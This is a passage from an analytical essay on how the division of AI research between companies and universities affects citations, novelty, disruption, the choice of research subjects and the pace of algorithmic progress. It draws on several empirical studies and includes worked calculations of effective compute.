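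Ideas took longest to develop when universities worked on them almost alone, but companies could read the same papers and mostly chose not to act on them. Google employed the inventor of diffusion models for at least four years before a Berkeley group made the method work well. Slow computers and small datasets also held neural networks back, and dividing the work differently in 1990 could have done little about that.

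Once companies became interested, the next large step usually came within about two years. In the first six cases, researchers on both sides could build on a published method. Anyone can check the Navier–Stokes proof, but only OpenAI could use the model that found it.

The seven successes in the table are poor evidence about the average idea, because the table leaves out good university ideas that nobody took up and methods that companies found and kept secret. Studies of thousands of papers at least partly avoid the first problem.

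### One researcher, two employers

Yue found that papers at leading AI conferences received an average of 115 citations in their first five years if a company was involved, compared with 38 if not. But companies tend to hire people whose work is already popular. To separate the employer's effect from the researcher's, Yue compared papers that the same researcher wrote in the same year with different teams.

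The data covered 3,965 people who listed both a university and a company on the same paper. Joelle Pineau, for instance, worked at both McGill University and Facebook. In 2018 she published with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, and with McGill colleagues on cancer treatment in mice and on a smart wheelchair.

In this comparison, the company advantage shrank from 202% to between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical method. Most of the original gap therefore came from who the companies had hired. The remaining advantage was largest among the most successful papers. A paper written entirely under company affiliations was 54% more likely to reach the top 5% by citations than one written entirely under university affiliations.

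Yue explains the advantage with a model of the trade-off between a company's resources and its constraints. A researcher has several ideas, each with a scientific value, S, and a commercial value, F. At a university, the researcher picks the idea with the highest S. At a company, the researcher has to pick the idea with the highest F, but the company's data, computers and engineers multiply that idea's scientific value by R.

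Suppose idea A has a scientific value of 10 and a commercial value of 2, while idea B has values of 7 and 9. The university chooses A and produces a paper worth 10. The company chooses B and produces a paper worth 7R, which is better science if R is above 10/7, or about 1.4. If R is 2, the company paper is worth 14. If A were also the best idea commercially, the company would choose it too, and its paper would be worth 20. In such cases the commercial constraint doesn't reduce the paper's scientific value, which would explain why the company's advantage is largest at the top.

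The constraint still shows up in the choice of subjects. Papers these researchers wrote with their company teams were 53% less likely to be in medicine, 74% less likely to be in biochemistry, and more likely to be in computer science.

Yue calls the citation advantage a conditional correlation because researchers may save certain ideas for the company. If they save them because the ideas need the company's machines, the advantage is still an effect of resources. Readers may also cite a Google paper partly because they trust the name, which would raise citations without improving the science.

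Yue thought it unlikely that companies might hold back weaker papers, since a company is more likely to block a paper for commercial reasons. The citation counts cover papers published before 2018, when companies let their staff publish quite freely. A similar study of recent papers would miss some of the companies' most valuable work.

Researchers can receive more citations per paper and still have less influence overall if they publish fewer papers. In the Census study, people who moved to industry wrote 65% fewer papers than expected. If each remaining paper received 44% more citations, their total citations would be about half the expected number (0.35 × 1.44 = 0.50). This is only a rough guide because the two studies cover different people, but it suggests that companies add more to the best individual papers than to the total supply of published research.

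### More citations, less novelty

Liang and colleagues compared industry and academic teams, using papers from major AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Among papers from 2015, those by all-industry teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited 10% than those by all-academic teams. Industry teams also produced 25 of the leading language and vision models of 2022, while academic teams produced two.

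Some of the citation gap reflects larger or more senior teams and differences between fields. Adjusted for these factors, the study's estimates imply that industry papers received roughly 20% more citations than academic ones, assuming the study used natural logarithms. That is within Yue's range, although the methods are quite different.

The advantage of company papers may be fairly recent. *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) also found that company papers attracted more citations and online attention. But an earlier study it describes, by Hartmann and Henkel, found that company and academic papers were of similar quality across 15,000 articles from 2004 to 2016.

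Academic teams did better on novelty. Liang and his co-authors measured this by which journals and conferences a paper cites together. Many papers cite two computer vision conferences, for example, but few cite a vision conference and a radiology journal. The method compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance, then scores a paper by its most unusual pairs. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper, and academic papers still scored higher after adjustment for field and team.

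This measure captures breadth better than originality. A paper that applies a standard network to chest X-rays may score high, while one that introduces a new kind of network could score low if it cites only machine learning papers. The result fits Yue's finding that researchers work on medicine and biology more often with their university teams, but it is weaker evidence that academics have better new ideas.

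Mixed teams did not combine the strengths of both sides. Their papers had more impact but less novelty when industry researchers were the first and last authors, who usually lead a project, and more novelty but less impact when academics led.

### The dispute over disruption

Some researchers try to measure whether a paper sends science in a new direction. They assume that a disruptive paper makes the work before it obsolete, so later authors cite the new paper and stop citing its references. The usual index is:

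D = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

Here f is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b is the number that cite both it and its references, and r is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means all the later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 means they all cite both it and its references. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) uses the common version that counts only papers published in the following five years.

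Liang and his co-authors found that industry papers scored 42% higher on average than academic papers. Chow and Poon found the reverse in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, which examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. It was a 2026 student project at the University of Hong Kong, which they published as a blog post with a dataset.

| Adjusted chance of reaching the top tenth | Academic | Mixed | Industry |
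|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9.4% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| Disruption | 10.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Both results can be correct, because Liang's team compared averages and Chow and Poon compared chances of reaching the top tenth. For example, if five of 100 industry papers score 0.8, 15 of 100 academic papers score 0.2, and all the others score zero, the industry average is 0.04 and the academic average is 0.03. But 15 of the 20 papers in the top tenth are academic.

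The samples also differ. Liang's team used well-known conferences, while Chow and Poon included anything that a large database labelled as AI. Such a database includes many papers that hardly anyone reads, which can score very well. If three later papers cite an obscure article without citing its references, and five others cite only those references, it scores 3/8 = 0.375. A famous paper that 60 later papers cite without its references, and 20 cite along with them, would score just 0.02 if 1,920 others cited only its references. If the database has no record of an article's references, the formula gives a perfect 1. Chow and Poon adjusted their results for other differences between papers, whereas the 42% is a simple comparison of averages.

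*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* followed individual researchers and gives some support to Chow and Poon. It found that people's work became less disruptive the longer they stayed in industry, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such studies.

Neither side of this dispute has strong evidence about the pace of progress, because the disruption index is a poor measure of importance. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that it captures whether a paper replaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. A paper introducing a slightly better network can therefore score highly if it replaces last year's. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that, among 41 million papers across all fields, those with unusual combinations of references tend to be less disruptive. So the pattern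 Liang's team found, with one group more novel and the other more disruptive, may have little to do with AI.

*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) tested how well eight versions of the disruption index could pick out the papers behind prestigious scientific prizes. A plain citation count did better than all eight.

### Which subjects get attention

Companies have probably changed the direction of AI research more clearly than its speed. Färber and Tampakis report that Klinger and colleagues (2020) studied about 90,000 AI preprints and found that papers with company involvement were more influential, even after adjusting for subject. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that AI research has concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies take part.

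This narrowing could speed progress up for a time. Deep learning works very well, and thousands of people improving the same kind of network can share tools and quickly build on each other's results. The danger, as Arrow described, is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which line of research will succeed. Neural networks and diffusion models both spent years out of fashion. If today's methods reach a limit, a field with few alternatives will take longer to find a way around it.

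Companies may not have caused most of the narrowing, since academics also had good reasons to adopt deep learning after 2012. But companies seem to have moved first. Färber and Tampakis report a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine learning papers, which found that academics took up fashionable topics about two years after companies did.

Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, found that the methods, tools and datasets in university and industry papers on language became more alike between 2000 and 2022, particularly after major technical changes. They welcome this because shared knowledge makes collaboration easier, but acknowledge that too much similarity can trap a field in one approach. Houssard's results are more reassuring about that risk. In a sample of about 9,000 papers with public code, teams that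 combined academic and industry researchers leaned towards industry's questions and practices, but purely academic work remained distinct and was still the largest group.

The effect on direction matters a great deal in safety research, because companies study their own products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. These subjects made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. But the companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while research on bias came almost entirely from universities.

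Both groups wrote little about what happens after an AI system is released. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid publishing bad news about their products. Academics lack the records of real use they would need to study these problems. Strauss and his co-authors therefore recommend giving outside researchers access to these records. This would probably help more than paying academics to write more papers without them.

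The companies' research choices have extra influence because other researchers cite their papers so often. Across all research on generative AI, the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the six universities about 22. The study used an OpenAI model to sort the safety papers, so the smaller differences between topics are less certain.

### How fast AI is advancing

Citations measure influence among researchers. To measure the pace of AI itself, researchers often use effective compute:

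effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress raises efficiency by letting a model reach the same performance with less compute. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by c × a. The number of years it takes to grow by a factor F is:

T = ln F / (ln c + ln a)

Training compute for the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Private money paid for almost all of this growth, which may be hard to sustain because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

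Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between 3-fold and 4-fold, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 9-fold when it follows the most efficient models of each period, with a range of 3-fold to 40-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

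The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The highest measures how little compute a newcomer needs to match an older model. A newcomer can save a lot of compute by training on a stronger model's answers, but this does little to advance the most capable models. Some of the lower estimates leave out gains from better data or the later stages of training. Companies also seldom disclose how much compute they used, so every estimate relies on few models and a lot of guesswork.

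### Where the algorithmic gains came from

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which inventions were responsible by removing modern components from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the components gave only a 7.9-fold one.

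Two changes mattered far more, because their benefit grows with compute. One was replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and the other was adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, the first gave a 352-fold gain and the second a 3.7-fold gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

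Both came from companies, Google and DeepMind, although the Transformer built on the attention mechanism developed in Montreal. *Who is leading in AI?* also credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large share of the inventions behind language models. On this evidence, the university inventions on Barnett's list contributed less to efficiency than their number suggests.

The 88% is uncertain because Gundlach's team ran small experiments and extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude. They also left out reasoning models and most improvements in data. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains, since developers now filter web text heavily and have models write much of their training material. Companies spend billions of dollars on this work and publish little about it. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were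 as large an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some tests.

If the finding about scale is right, the two factors in the formula are not independent. A Transformer saves far more compute in a huge training run than in a small one, so the companies' spending increased the value of ideas that already existed. Universities with small machines would have gained much less from the same ideas.

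*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the test scores and training compute of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to separate improvements that all developers shared from those particular to one. Shared progress made models 7.5 times more efficient over just under two years, or roughly threefold a year. Among the most capable models, the amount of compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

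For small models, shared and private improvements contributed about equally to efficiency. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. This is evidence that private knowledge is valuable, but the measure counts only the compute used to train the model itself, so a developer that trains on text written by a larger model looks more efficient than it is.

### What losing shared ideas would cost

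If compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes ln 1,000 / ln 12 = 2.8 years. If half the algorithmic gain, measured in logarithms, disappears, perhaps because companies and universities stop sharing methods, the yearly algorithmic factor falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. The same thousandfold gain then takes 3.6 years. The last column repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's 5-fold and Ho's 10-fold.

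| Time for a thousandfold gain | 4-fold and 3-fold | 5-fold and 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| Half the algorithmic gain lost | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Half the compute growth lost | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

Losing half of either would noticeably slow progress but not stop it. Which loss would matter more depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which experts disagree about. The last row probably understates the damage, because slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from algorithms that work best at large scale.

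A company that keeps a method secret still benefits from it, so progress on the leading models might hardly slow while everyone else fell behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that secrecy could substantially slow developers with small budgets, but argues that they would still catch up in the long run as long as some shared progress continued.

So far, secrecy has not visibly slowed progress in the leading models. OpenAI stopped describing how it trained its best models in 2023, and DeepMind's stricter publication rules became public in 2025. Over the same period, progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which began to appear in September 2024, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The companies also spent far more on computing in these years, so progress might have been faster still if they had shared their methods.

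Companies' own use of AI could widen the gap. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, according to Globaia. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right, when such a company keeps a method to itself for six months, outsiders now fall about as far behind as they would have in a year at the old pace.

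### The missing comparison

No study has observed AI research without the division. Nearly all company researchers trained at universities, and nearly all university researchers use companies' software, chips or models. This overlap also complicates Yue's comparison between two employers on a smaller scale, since a professor may take an idea from the company back to the university team. That would improve the university papers and make the company's contribution look smaller than it is.

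Comparing countries does not help much either, because researchers in China, Switzerland and the United States read the same papers. A country with weak companies still benefits from Google's published work.

The answer also depends on what the division is compared with. Without private laboratories, Hinton's group could still have trained AlexNet, but nobody would have spent billions of dollars on language models. Without universities, companies would have lacked most of their trained staff and many of their starting ideas. A more realistic alternative would keep both but have companies publish sooner, for example, or governments buy more computers. Public funders could measure how much extra computing time helps academics by choosing at random among equally good applications for it and comparing what the winners and losers achieved. This would test the effect of only one part of the division.

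Citation counts are a poor measure of how the division affects progress. They exclude everything that companies keep secret, and they reflect little of the value of teaching or reporting failed experiments. Authors also stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge; for example, few people who train a neural network today cite the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

Citations also don't measure how much time a discovery saved. If two groups are a month apart in reaching the same result, the first may collect thousands of citations for bringing it forward by a month. An obscure paper that gives someone else the missing idea five years early would speed up progress far more. The only way to estimate such savings is to reconstruct what rivals knew at the time, as with AlphaFold 2. Even with regular contest scores as evidence, that estimate ranged from four to eight years.
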